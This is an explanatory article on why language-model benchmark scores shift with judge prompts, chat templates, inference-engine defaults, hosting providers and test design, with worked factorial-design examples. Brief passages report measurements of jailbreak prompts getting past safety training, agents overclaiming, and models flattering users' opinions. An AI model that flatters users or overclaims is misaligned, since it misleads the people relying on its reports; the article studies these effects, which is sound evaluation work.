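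In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested the kind of tool that Hua and colleagues recommend. They gave five judge models the same answers to mark, with five phrasings of the marking instructions, on 12 datasets of dialogues, summaries and answers to questions. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The judge models reached 0.89 when an identical prompt was repeated, but averaged 0.40 across different phrasings. People who worked from the different phrasings reached 0.80.

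The effect on rankings depended on the task. When judges marked four models' answers to factual questions for correctness, changing the phrasing altered 43.3% of the ranking positions, and first place switched between two of the models. On one set of dialogues, the ranking never changed. Each ranking used only 100 answers per task, averaged over three samples, so models with similar scores could easily change order.

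The two studies of judges are compatible because they gave the judges different tasks. Hua and colleagues' judge only had to decide whether an answer such as "D" matched the correct option, and on multiple-choice questions it agreed almost perfectly with human markers. It did less well on NarrativeQA, where answers are short phrases about a story. Subasic and colleagues asked for grades, often on a scale of 1 to 5 or 1 to 10, which leaves more room for interpretation. A judge therefore works well for recognising a correct option in unexpected wording, but when it grades open-ended answers, the evaluator also has to control the judge's prompt.

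### Why the same text is not the same treatment

Giving every model the same template removes the template as a confound, but the result can still depend on which template the evaluator chose. The same change can help one model and hurt another, even within the same model family. *LEVANTE-bench* found that a system message describing the model as an expert raised InternVL 8B's score on visual puzzles by 12.7 points and lowered InternVL 2B's by 20.3, changing the gap between them by 33 points. In Mizrahi and colleagues' tests, replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%.

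Meincke and colleagues measured the share of questions that each model answered correctly in most of 100 attempts. When the prompt said "I order" instead of "Please", GPT-4o's share was 4.0 percentage points higher, though this could be chance, and GPT-4o-mini's was 6.6 points lower. GPT-4o's lead was therefore about 11 points larger with the command than with the polite request.

One reason for such differences is that developers train their models on different prompts, including different chat templates. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) lists the chat templates of five models. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 each have their own special markers for the speaker's role, Phi-3 uses simpler tags, Mistral puts instructions in brackets, and DeepSeek-7B-Chat just writes the role names as ordinary words. An evaluator who applies each model's own template gives the models different text. One who sends plain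 text to all of them gives them the same text, but it is less like the conversations in their training data. (The software may also add tokens of its own.)

Using a model's own chat template can lower its score. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that it reduced accuracy on all six models tested, usually by a substantial amount. Such drops may come from the scoring method rather than a lack of knowledge in the model. In Verma's MMLU test, one model fell below chance with a chat template because the scoring rule checked the wrong place for the answer letter.

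The prompt template affects a ranking more when the models' scores are close together. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, compared 15 models with prompts ranging from generic to specific. A typical model's overall score varied by 0.034 between prompts, which is 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models. The strongest models stayed clearly ahead of the weakest whichever prompt they received, but the models in the middle had such similar scores that a change of prompt moved some of them by up to seven places.

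Choosing the best prompt for each model is hard because the ranking of prompts can change with the sample of questions. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried 20 prompts with three models on GSM8K and MMLU. They drew five random samples of 200 questions from each benchmark and looked for the best prompt in each sample. Depending on the model and benchmark, three to five different prompts came first across the five samples. Clearly bad prompts did badly every time, but the order of the good ones depended heavily on which questions were in the sample.

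## What else does the evaluation software change unnoticed?

The software that runs a benchmark can add a token to the prompt, discourage the model from repeating words, cut its answers short or score something other than what the evaluator intended, usually without warning. The evaluator may then attribute a change in score to the hardware, the precision or the prompt. Several of the largest effects that researchers have traced come from default settings, which are easy to correct once someone knows about them. Smaller differences remain after these corrections because inference engines also round and add numbers differently.

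### Six implementations on one GPU

In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr ran five open models in five inference engines: vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama, which is built on llama.cpp. The reference was Hugging Face's transformers library. Every run used an H100 GPU, FP16 weights, greedy decoding and a batch size of one. To stop the engines from applying their own chat templates, they applied each model's template beforehand and passed on the finished text.

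The table gives the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores, in percentage points. SimpleQA Verified is a set of short factual questions.

| Model | GSM8K | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.38 | 4.08 | 3.19 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.24 | 3.54 | 5.14 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 16.60 | 8.59 | 5.71 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.09 | 5.30 | 2.57 | 0.38 |
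| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 0.38 | 3.45 | 5.71 | 1.37 |

The DeepSeek model had the largest gap, scoring 78.47% on GSM8K in transformers and 61.87% in Ollama. Its final answers differed between the two programs on 27% of the questions. On GPQA-Diamond, its answers were on average more than 9,000 tokens shorter in Ollama. The share of adversarial prompts that got past its safety training varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines.

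Pape and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test on L40 GPUs with the DeepSeek model and Llama. The gaps were 17.2 and 11.5 points, slightly larger than on the H100, so the type of GPU is unlikely to be the cause. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 hardly changed the gaps either.

When all five models ran in the same engine, they ranked in the same order as in transformers in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark. This was a fairly easy test, because most of the models' scores were far apart. In the one exception, two models with close scores swapped places on GPQA-Diamond. Qwen3 4B led the DeepSeek model 35.86% to 33.33% in transformers but trailed it 35.35% to 35.86% in LMDeploy.

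Running the models in different engines can also reverse their ranking. On GSM8K, Llama leads the DeepSeek model by 5.8 points if both run in transformers and by 12.4 if both run in Ollama. But the DeepSeek model leads by 4.2 if it runs in transformers and Llama runs in Ollama.

### Defaults that change the prompt or the decoding

Two of Ollama's defaults explain most of the largest gaps. One is that Ollama puts a token marking the beginning of a text before the prompt, even when the evaluator has told it to leave the prompt unchanged. Llama's template already includes this token, so the model probably reads it twice. LMDeploy also adds the token for the DeepSeek model.

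The other default is a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes recently used tokens less likely. The usual rule divides such a token's logit by 1.1 if it is positive and multiplies it by 1.1 if it is negative. Suppose a model has to repeat the number 18 in a calculation and gives it a logit of 22. The penalty reduces this to 20, so a wrong number with a logit of 21 now ranks higher. Such a penalty is especially unsuitable for mathematical working, which repeats numbers all the time.

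Pape and colleagues corrected each default separately and measured the scores again.

| Correction | Model | GSM8K | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama, extra token removed | Llama 3.1 8B | 74.30 → 82.64 | 22.22 → 26.77 |
| Ollama, extra token removed | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.87 → 69.22 | 27.27 → 29.29 |
| Ollama, penalty switched off | Llama 3.1 8B | 74.30 → 75.97 | 22.22 → 24.24 |
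| Ollama, penalty switched off | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.87 → 73.54 | 27.27 → 28.79 |
| LMDeploy, extra token removed | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 73.54 → 78.24 | 35.86 → 35.86 |

For Llama on GSM8K, the two Ollama corrections add up to 10.0 points, so they seem to account for the whole 9.9-point gap between Ollama and transformers. For the DeepSeek model they add up to 19.0 points, more than the 16.6-point gap, so the two effects must overlap. With LMDeploy corrected, the DeepSeek model's GSM8K scores differ by at most 0.3 points across all the software except Ollama.

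Neither correction matters for Qwen3 4B. Its template has no beginning-of-text token, and switching off the penalty left its scores unchanged. Running every model in Ollama with the default settings would therefore have lowered the scores of Llama and the DeepSeek model but not Qwen's.

Pape and colleagues saw Llama's GSM8K score fall by 10 points even with 16-bit weights, but a loss like this is easily blamed on quantisation or the hardware. Someone who moves a model from transformers on a server to Ollama on a workstation usually changes the GPU too, and often the precision, because many of Ollama's standard downloads are 4-bit files.

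Default length limits can distort scores even more. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues, 2026) lists the defaults of the software tested: vLLM stops after 16 new tokens, Hugging Face's tools stop after 20, and Ollama has no limit. In Verma's test of length limits, Qwen3-8B scored 1.4% on GSM8K with a limit of 16 tokens.

Masoudian and colleagues ran three models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights on six benchmarks. With greedy decoding and the same length limit everywhere, Llama-3.2-1B's scores in transformers differed by an average of 5.5 points from its scores in Ollama, and by 4.9 points from its scores when the prompts went through LangChain, a library for building applications with language models. LangChain used the same Hugging Face model in memory, so the 4.9-point difference must come from how it handled the prompt. For Gemma-3-1B,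 the two differences were only 1.0 and 0.2 points.

vLLM matched transformers almost exactly for Llama and Gemma but differed by 2.5 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Masoudian and colleagues attribute this to vLLM's kernels. A repetition penalty seems a likelier cause. Their list of defaults gives Qwen a penalty of 1.1 in transformers and 1.0 in vLLM, and the greedy settings they describe don't mention a penalty. When they did set it to 1.1 everywhere, Qwen's average difference on factual benchmarks fell from 1.7 points to 0.7, even though they had switched to random sampling at the same time.

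Their main estimate is that the software itself causes about 39% of the variance between frameworks that a user sees with default settings. They calculated this by dividing the variance under greedy decoding by the variance under each framework's defaults. If the greedy runs still contained an unmatched penalty, part of the 39% also comes from a default that an evaluator could correct.

### Differences that remain after the corrections

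Engines also differ in their rounding errors, as GPUs do. Pape and colleagues switched off or replaced several features one at a time, using three of their models.

Prefix caching stores an engine's work on the beginning of a prompt and reuses it for later prompts that begin the same way. The engine then processes the prompt in pieces, which changes the order in which it adds numbers. Switching prefix caching off raised or lowered GSM8K scores by at most 1.1 points. It usually changed GPQA-Diamond scores by a point or less, but the DeepSeek model gained 3.5 points, or seven questions, in Ollama. CUDA graphs, which let an engine record a sequence of GPU operations and replay it, changed GPQA-Diamond scores by up to 1.5 points.

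Evaluation software also differs in how it breaks ties. In FP16, two tokens can have identical logits. Transformers then takes the token with the lower vocabulary number, whereas LMDeploy takes whichever its parallel search happens to return. When Pape and colleagues made LMDeploy follow the transformers rule, the DeepSeek model's GPQA-Diamond score fell from 35.86% to 32.32% and Qwen3 4B's from 35.35% to 34.85%. That put Qwen back in front, so the only rank reversal in the study depended on how one engine broke ties.

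None of these features consistently raised or lowered scores, and no single model layer caused the drift. Transformers had the best average rank over all models and benchmarks, but its lead over each of the other engines could be due to chance. Differences can also arise within one engine. When Verma changed only the software component that calculates attention, the generated text changed for 39% to 55% of prompts.

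Rounding errors could produce the GPQA-Diamond gaps of 3 to 5 points in the first table, because each question is worth half a point. If 40 of the 198 marks switched between right and wrong at random, the score would change with a standard deviation of about 3.2 points, so gaps of that size between the best and worst of six programs are not surprising.

Running more questions averages out numerical drift, but it doesn't remove the effect of a default setting such as the repetition penalty, which shifts a model's score in one direction.

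### A date that looked like a hardware effect

Llama-3.2's chat template inserts the current date into the system message. When Cooper and colleagues compared GPUs, some sets of runs spanned two calendar days, so supposedly identical configurations received different prompts. Up to 37.6% of prompts then produced different texts on different GPUs, in comparisons that would otherwise have shown no difference.

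The date affected both the ordinary engine and the researchers' remedy. If they hadn't noticed it, they would have concluded that fixing the order of addition fails on more than a third of prompts, when it fails on almost none. The date also made repeated runs with different random seeds look unstable.

The templates of the other two models in the study contain no date. Without a fixed date, Llama-3.2 would have looked far more sensitive to hardware than it is, and the comparisons between models and between GPUs would both have been wrong. Saving the exact tokens that reach the model is a simple way to catch this kind of error.

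### Three packages that scored different things

Evaluation packages supply a benchmark's questions, prompts and marking rules, and these can differ between packages even when the evaluator chooses the same settings. In a side experiment for *SafetyRepro*, Li and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct through three widely used packages. In each, they requested BF16, greedy decoding, no worked examples, 300 questions and the same random seed. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, and BBQ tests for social bias.

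| | lm-evaluation-harness | HELM-lite | Inspect AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the package compares on TruthfulQA | The probability of each full answer | The probability of each answer joined to the question | The probability of the letters A to D |
| TruthfulQA score (%) | 46.0 | 61.7 | 67.7 |
| BBQ score (%) | – | 91.0 | 68.3 |

Comparing full answers and comparing answer letters test the model differently. On a TruthfulQA question about a popular myth, comparing full answers measures which sentence the model gives the highest probability, and the myth may score highest because people have written it so often. Comparing letters has the model choose from a labelled list, where it may select the true statement. The greedy decoding setting had no effect because none of the packages generated any text.

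The packages also used different chat templates, and each drew its own sample of 300 questions. Sampling alone can't explain the 21.7-point gap on TruthfulQA, because the difference between two such samples has a standard error of only about 4 points. Li and colleagues do not separate how much of the rest came from the prompt, the chat template and the scoring rule, which would have required rewriting the tasks inside each package. The scoring rule is the most likely main cause, since changing it alone moved this model's TruthfulQA score by up to 47 points in their main experiment.

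### Requests that never reach the model

Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, tested whether small models could make valid tool calls, which are structured requests to run a program or function. Normally the evaluator sends the list of tools separately from the conversation. The engine has to write this list into the prompt and detect a tool call in the model's reply, and it can fail at either step.

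Ollama checks a flag in each model's template to decide whether to accept requests that include a list of tools, and it rejected every such request for Phi-3 and Gemma-3. The test program retried, gave up and saved a generic error message as though the model had written it. Counting valid tool calls would then have given both models a score of 0%, although neither had run.

The same weights ran without trouble in llama.cpp. With its default settings, vLLM rejected the request for both models Tang and Zheng tried in it. SGLang accepted the request but returned the tool call as ordinary text. An evaluator who didn't know this might conclude that a model had lost its ability to use tools when it moved to another server.

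Describing the tools in the prompt avoids the rejections, but it doesn't suit every model. It raised the rate of valid calls from 59% to 91% for the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5-Coder, but lowered it from 60% to 44% for Llama-3.2, which has built-in support for tool calls. When Tang and Zheng used both methods together, Llama reached 82%. Each rate comes from only eight attempts at a task, which is too few to rank the models, but the results do show that using the same interface for every model can favour some over others.

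Another setting forces the model to produce a valid tool call every time. With it on, all nine local models passed a single-step test, but the weaker ones could no longer finish on their own. One took 869 turns in a single task before the researchers stopped it.

### Models behind a commercial service

People who reach a model through a commercial service can't inspect most of this software. Several companies may host the same open model, each with its own engine, hardware and settings. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers and averaged four runs for each. The scores depended on the provider for every model, though by varying amounts. It found several causes:

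- Some providers rejected requests because they had received too many.
- Some returned empty answers, or cut answers off before the length limit.
- Some applied a lower length limit than they advertised.
- A few answers took longer than the ten minutes allowed.
- One provider did not receive the setting for reasoning effort from the routing service in between, so gpt-oss-120b performed the same at all three levels.

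Epoch AI retried a failed request up to three times before marking the question wrong. This makes sense in a test of providers, but a comparison of models would then count failures from an overloaded server as wrong answers. For its published model scores, Epoch AI normally makes sure no such errors remain. It also found that providers served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. A leaderboard that tests models as soon as they come out may therefore underrate them.

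The programming interface can also change a model's score, even with a single provider. Epoch AI cites a report by the developer MiniMax that scores on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, differed by 23 points between MiniMax's own interface and the standard one that most providers imitate. OpenAI reported a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer interface.

A few bad runs do not explain all of these differences. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes a test in which the company Artificial Analysis ran gpt-oss-120b 32 times per provider on a 2025 mathematics competition and still found surprising differences between providers.

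Providers can also give different results without any visible error. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports a test in which gpt-oss-120b judged evidence that was sometimes conflicting. With the same prompts and greedy decoding, two hosting routes gave the same verdict in 217 of 279 cases. The model wrongly chose a side in 48.3% of the conflicting cases on the first route and 38.8% on the second. The paper doesn't claim a real difference, because the confidence intervals overlap. But both routes judged the same cases, and 28 verdicts changed from choosing a side on the first route to "conflicting" on the second, while only five changed the other way. Such an uneven split would very rarely occur by chance.

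The evidence in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) is weaker. A DeepSeek model missed the target detail in 61% of runs with one provider and 42% with another. With about 50 runs per provider, that difference is borderline statistically significant.

Routing services add another variable because they forward each request to one of several providers. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026) used one such service, OpenRouter, to label the ideology of sentences from British party manifestos. They sent every sentence 100 times to each of eight models, hosted by 33 providers in total, at temperature 0. Depending on the model, between 26% and 92% of sentences received the same label every time.

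For five of the eight models, most of the variance arose within providers, perhaps because batch sizes changed with demand, so choosing a single provider would not have solved the problem. The same task was perfectly reproducible on the researchers' own hardware.

Outsiders can test whether a provider's outputs have drifted from the original model's, but this reveals little about benchmark scores. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured drift by sending the same requests many times and comparing the distribution of replies with a reference. It found little detectable association between drift and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond. This is plausible because answers that change from right to wrong are often offset by others that change from wrong to right.

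### How often papers name the engine

Readers of a published score often can't tell which software produced it. Pape and colleagues counted 200 inference engines and hosting or routing services in January 2026. They also used a language model to search more than 35,000 papers from five leading conferences between 2023 and 2025, and found 9,018 whose experiments ran open text-generation models.

Of these papers, 2,257 had no link to code, and only 820 of those (36%) named the engine in the text. Another 6,098 linked to a GitHub repository. Of those repositories, 3,860 (63%) included a file listing the software the project needs or describing how to set it up, 1,778 had code but no such file, and 460 were missing or contained no code. The remaining 663 papers linked to other sites, which the survey did not check for these files.

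The counts are approximate. When the researchers checked 50 papers by hand at each stage, they agreed with 88% of the language model's decisions about relevance, 96% of those about code links and 94% of those about engines. The 63% figure also overstates the share of results an outsider could reproduce, because a list of required software may not specify versions and rarely records defaults such as Ollama's repetition penalty.

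## How does a factorial design separate the model from its test conditions?

In a full factorial design, an evaluator runs every model under every combination of conditions. Two models, two precisions and two prompt templates require eight runs. The evaluator then subtracts one model's score from the other's under each set of conditions. Averaging these differences gives the overall gap between the models, and comparing them shows which conditions enlarge, shrink or reverse that gap. Testing both models under a single shared set of conditions needs fewer runs, but it removes only the effects that are the same size for both models.

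### A score as a sum of effects

Statisticians write the score of model m in precision p, with template t and on hardware h, as a sum:

S(m, p, t, h) = μ + M(m) + P(p) + T(t) + H(h) + MP(m, p) + MT(m, t) + MH(m, h) + PT(p, t) + PH(p, h) + TH(t, h) + … + ε

μ is the average of all the scores in the grid. The one-letter terms give the main effects, where a factor's main effect is the average change in score when that factor changes, taken over all levels of the other factors. The two-letter terms are interactions, which arise when one factor's effect depends on the level of another. For example, MT(m, t) is the effect of template t on model m's score beyond its average effect across the models. The dots stand for interactions among three or more factors, and ε is random noise.

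If models A and B share the same conditions, the difference between their scores is

S(A, p, t, h) − S(B, p, t, h) = [M(A) − M(B)] + [MP(A, p) − MP(B, p)] + [MT(A, t) − MT(B, t)] + [MH(A, h) − MH(B, h)] + … + noise

Subtracting B's score from A's removes every term without an M. For example, if a template lowers A's score by 8 points and B's by 2, its main effect of −5 points cancels, but the interaction lowers A's score relative to B's by 6 points.

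Two test conditions can also interact with each other. *Understanding Evaluation Illusion in Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) reports an interaction between precision and hardware. With the same model, templates and decoding method, scores differed between GPU types in BF16, but in FP32 the scores from an L40 and an A100 matched to two decimal places.

### A worked example

The scores in this table are invented and contain no noise.

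| Precision and template | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, T1 | 70 | 72 | −2 |
| 16-bit, T2 | 74 | 70 | +4 |
| 4-bit, T1 | 68 | 66 | +2 |
| 4-bit, T2 | 72 | 64 | +8 |
| Average | 71 | 68 | +3 |

A leads by 3 points on average, which is the main effect of the model.

A's lead over B depends on the template. It averages 0 points with T1 (from −2 and +2) and 6 points with T2 (from +4 and +8). This 6-point increase is the model-by-template interaction, and it arises because T2 raises A's average score by 4 points and lowers B's by 2. The template's main effect is only +1 point, so someone who looked only at the average over both models would think the template hardly mattered.

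Precision also changes A's lead over B, which averages 1 point at 16 bits and 5 points at 4 bits. This model-by-precision interaction of 4 points arises because quantisation lowers A's score by 2 points and B's by 6.

In 16 bits with T1, the ranking reverses and B leads by 2 points. An evaluator who tested only that configuration would have tested both models under the same conditions and still picked B, which is worse in the other three. B would be the right choice for someone who plans to run the model in 16 bits with T1. The average lead of 3 points weights all four configurations equally, which may not match how anyone uses the models.

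Suppose the evaluator runs A in 4 bits and B in 16 bits, both with T1. The difference is 68 − 72 = −4, so B seems clearly better. Half of that gap is B's lead when both models run in 16 bits, and the other half is A's loss from quantisation. With both models in 4 bits, A would lead by 2. Adding the second template does not remove the mismatch in precision. A would then average 70 and B 71, a difference of −1, which is the average lead of +3 plus the −4 main effect of precision.

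An average effect may not match the effect in any individual case. Rocke (2026), in *Factorial Designs at Two Levels*, analyses an experiment in which raising the temperature by 20 degrees increased a yield by 23 on average. In the four combinations of the other two factors, the increases were 12, 14, 31 and 35. With language models, even the direction of the effect can differ. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, found that splitting questions into sub-tasks made one model 16.8 points worse at avoiding flattery of the user's opinions and another 18.8 points better.

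### Changing one condition at a time

Many evaluators start from a baseline and change one thing at a time. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) did this with the random seed, dataset version, instruction position, answer option order and number of GPUs sharing the model. It measured each effect as the absolute difference from a control group, which shows how much a condition can matter but not whether it raises or lowers scores.

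In the invented example, this approach needs four runs. The baseline, A in 16 bits with T1, scores 70. Switching only the model to B gives 72, switching only the precision to 4 bits gives 68, and switching only the prompt to T2 gives 74. The evaluator would conclude that B is 2 points better and T2 adds 4 points, and would expect B with T2 to score 76 in 16 bits, but it scores 70. The evaluator can't detect any of the interactions from these four runs, because B never runs in 4 bits or with T2, and A never runs in 4 bits with T2.

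Making the same changes to B takes six runs in total and shows how precision and template each affect the lead. These runs still can't measure the precision-by-template interaction or the three-way interaction, which exists if the template changes the lead by a different amount in 4 bits than in 16. The invented numbers contain neither interaction, so the six runs would correctly predict A's lead of 8 in the missing configuration. With real models, an evaluator would have to run that configuration to know whether the prediction was correct.

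*Do Interactions Matter?* (Box, 1989) describes an experiment in which an engineer at the bearing manufacturer SKF tested two levels each of heat treatment, ring shape and cage design in all eight combinations. The cage design made little difference, but changing the heat treatment and the ring shape together made bearings last five times as long. Box suggests that manufacturers missed this for decades because engineers usually changed one factor at a time.

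A factorial design also uses each run to estimate more than one effect. In the eight-run grid, every main effect is the difference between two averages of four scores. If the evaluator changes one factor at a time instead, each effect is the difference between two single scores and has four times the noise variance. To match the grid's accuracy, the evaluator would have to run each of the four settings four times, or 16 runs in all.

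One-at-a-time testing is easier to justify when the aim is to find a good setting than when it is to measure effects. In simulations based on five engineering experiments, *How One-Factor-at-a-Time Experimentation Can Lead to Greater Improvements* found that adaptive one-at-a-time plans sometimes did better on average than orthogonal arrays, a kind of factorial design. One-at-a-time testing might therefore be a reasonable way to tune a prompt for one model, but comparing two models requires knowing how the effects of the test conditions differ between them.

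### Items, machines and run order

Every configuration should use the same questions. Questions vary in difficulty, so if A and B answered different ones, part of the difference between their scores would come from the questions. When the questions are shared, each question's overall difficulty cancels, just as a shared template's main effect does.

Statisticians call this blocking: they group runs that have some unwanted influence in common and compare the models within each group. NIST's *Randomized block designs* calls such influences nuisance factors, and its examples include the operator, the time of day and the room temperature. For a benchmark, the machine is an obvious one. The simplest solution is to run the whole grid on every machine. If there is time for only four runs on each of two machines, the evaluator can divide the eight configurations like this:

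| Machine 1 | Machine 2 |
|---|---|
| A, 16-bit, T1 | A, 16-bit, T2 |
| A, 4-bit, T2 | A, 4-bit, T1 |
| B, 16-bit, T2 | B, 16-bit, T1 |
| B, 4-bit, T1 | B, 4-bit, T2 |

Each machine runs each model twice, each precision twice and each template twice. If machine 2 lowers every score by a point, it distorts the three-way interaction but not the main effects or two-way interactions. Running all of model A's configurations on machine 1 and all of model B's on machine 2 would have added the whole point to A's lead.

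Some influences are unknown in advance, so the evaluator can't block for them. UT Austin's *Randomized Complete Block Designs* recommends blocking for influences such as machine, batch or time, and randomisation for others, such as the order of treatments. For example, an automatic software update halfway through the experiment would affect only the later runs. If those runs were all in 4 bits, the update's effect would look like an effect of precision. Running the tests in random order makes it unlikely that the update's effect will be mistaken for that of any one factor.

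Repeating runs, or replication, lets the evaluator estimate the noise. With one run per configuration, the invented example has eight scores and eight quantities to estimate: the overall average, three main effects, three two-way interactions and one three-way interaction. No scores are left over to estimate the noise, so the evaluator has to assume that the three-way interaction is zero or repeat some runs. Similarly, Purdue University's *Complete Block Design* notes that measuring whether a treatment works differently from block to block takes more than one observation of each treatment per block. To find out whether A's lead depends on the machine, the evaluator should therefore run both models more than once on each machine.

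Repeated runs are useful only if they vary whatever the evaluator wants to generalise over. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared Nvidia's H200 with AMD's MI300X. Qwen3-235B's rate of made-up answers differed by 2.58 percentage points between the two chips, but it also differed by 2.38 points between two H200 servers (24.01% and 21.63%). With only one server of each kind, the researchers could easily have mistaken a difference this large between servers for an effect of the chip.

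### Levels that exist only within other levels

The two H200 servers are nested within their GPU type because neither has an MI300X version. The evaluator therefore cannot cross servers with GPU types as they would cross templates with precisions. A conclusion about GPU types depends on the number of servers of each type, however many questions each server handled.

Precision causes a similar problem when only one GPU supports a format. Suppose a new GPU can run a model in 16 bits and in a 4-bit floating-point format, while an old one can run it only in 16 bits, so only three of the four combinations are possible. Comparing the two formats on the new GPU gives the effect of precision on that GPU, and comparing the two GPUs in 16 bits gives the effect of hardware in that format. Comparing 4 bits on the new GPU with 16 bits on the old one would mix the two effects. The evaluator can't measure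 the interaction between precision and hardware, because that requires scores from all four combinations, but can still compare the models fairly by running both in all three available ones.

Sometimes the precision is part of the model. OpenAI's gpt-oss, for example, has no 16-bit original to include in the factorial design, so comparing it with a 16-bit model measures each model together with the format its developer chose.

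Loading a large model takes time, so an evaluator may load it once in each precision and run every template before switching. Any fault in one loading, such as a wrong setting, then affects all the scores in that precision. Testing more templates won't reveal the fault, but loading the model again might.

### Running only part of the grid

A full grid of two models, three precisions, four templates, three GPUs and three engines already has 216 configurations. A fractional factorial design runs a carefully chosen subset of them, but this makes some effects impossible to tell apart.

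The four configurations on machine 1 in the table above are half of the full grid. With the invented scores, they give these estimates:

| Effect | All eight runs | Machine 1's four runs |
|---|---|---|
| A's lead over B | +3 | +3 |
| Going from 16 to 4 bits | −4 | −1 |
| Going from T1 to T2 | +1 | +3 |

The half-grid estimates the lead correctly but makes quantisation look almost harmless. In these four runs, each model has its better template in 4 bits and its worse one in 16 bits, so the difference between templates offsets most of the loss from quantisation. The estimated effect of precision is its main effect plus half the model-by-template interaction, −4 + 6/2 = −1. Statisticians call two effects mixed in this way aliased.

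According to NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, every main effect in a design of this kind is aliased with the interaction between the other two factors. The lead is therefore aliased with the precision-by-template interaction, and the design estimated it correctly only because that interaction is zero in the invented numbers. *Effect Aliasing in Observational Studies* (2024) describes the skill in such designs as aliasing effects thought to be important with ones thought to be negligible. For anyone who wants to know how the conditions change the lead, the model's interactions are important, but this small design aliases them with main effects.

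Larger fractions of the full factorial design separate effects much better. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) tested five changes to the way small language models are built and trained. Of the 32 possible combinations, it trained the 16 with an odd number of changes switched on, each twice. In this design, every main effect is aliased only with a four-way interaction, and every two-way interaction only with a three-way one. An evaluator could use the same pattern for two models, two precisions, two templates, two GPUs and two engines. If three-way and four-way interactions are small, the evaluator could then estimate from the 16 configurations how each condition changes one model's lead over the other.

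A fraction saves less than it seems to if most of the work is generating answers. Suppose an evaluator can generate 8,000 answers, either 1,000 in each of eight configurations or 2,000 in each of four. *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization* (2026) compares such designs for experiments in which each unit, here a question, receives only one combination. If every effect is the same for every unit, the fraction and the full grid are equally precise. Otherwise the fraction is more precise on average, but only by the variation in the aliased effects. Fractions are most useful when adding a configuration itself takes a lot of work or money, for example to quantise another file or rent another GPU.

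A computer can also choose the subset of configurations to test. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before answering, planned 242 configurations this way but completed only 167 because of rate limits and database problems. The study could still estimate all 22 main effects and 28 two-way interactions, though some less precisely. It had to leave out one level of one factor.

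### Fifteen prompt components in 21 prompts

Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026), in *TCARD*, tested a very small fraction of the possible combinations to find out which parts of a prompt help. They took 15 short components, such as "Think through this step by step", a worked example, and an instruction to check the answer. Models tend to follow instructions less well when there are many of them, so each prompt contained exactly three components. That leaves 455 possible prompts, and each design used 21 of them. Llama 3.1 8B answered the same 200 GSM8K problems with every prompt in a design, which took 4,200 answers instead of the 91,000 needed to test all 455 prompts.

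Their algorithm chooses prompts so that every component appears about equally often, here four or five times, and the pairings are as even as possible. A pilot test of each component alone helped set the balance between these two aims. The researchers compared the resulting designs with several others, including 21 prompts picked at random.

Such a small design can't measure interactions. Fifteen components form 105 pairs, but 21 prompts of three components contain at most 63, so at least 42 pairs never appear. The analysis therefore estimated only main effects and assumed that the interactions were negligible. The main effects are also relative, because every prompt has exactly three components and adding one means leaving out another.

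All three designs tuned with the pilot data identified two instructions as harmful: to set up equations before calculating, and to organise the information in a table or list. Xie and colleagues also say that each of these designs identified three or four components that passed both statistical analyses, but their table shows no such components for one of the designs.

They then tested the rankings on new problems, where the model scored about 83% with no components in the prompt. For eight of the nine designs, adding the three lowest-ranked components reduced accuracy by 4.2 to 7.1 points. The largest gain from adding the highest-ranked components was 1.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6, so it could easily be chance. The randomly chosen design did about as well as the tuned ones, with a gain of 1.1 points from its highest-ranked components and a loss of 6.7 from its lowest-ranked. Twenty-one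 prompts were therefore enough to find large harmful effects, but not to find small gains or to show that the new algorithm gives better prompts.

This study used only one model. To compare two, an evaluator could run both with the same 21 prompts and subtract one model's score from the other's for each prompt. The average difference would estimate one model's lead over the other across those prompts, and fitting the 15 effects to the differences would show which components favour which model.

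### Analysis of variance

Analysis of variance divides the total variation in the scores among the terms of the sum. In the invented example, the eight scores average 69.5. Their squared distances from this average add up to 78, which divides as follows.

| Term | Sum of squares | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 18 | 23% |
| Precision | 32 | 41% |
| Template | 2 | 3% |
| Model by precision | 8 | 10% |
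| Model by template | 18 | 23% |
| All others | 0 | 0% |

The important rows for comparing models are the model and its interactions, because a factor's own share doesn't show how much it affects the ranking. Precision has the largest share, but its main effect cancels when both models run at the same precision. The template's own share is only 3%, yet changing the template reverses the ranking at 16 bits.

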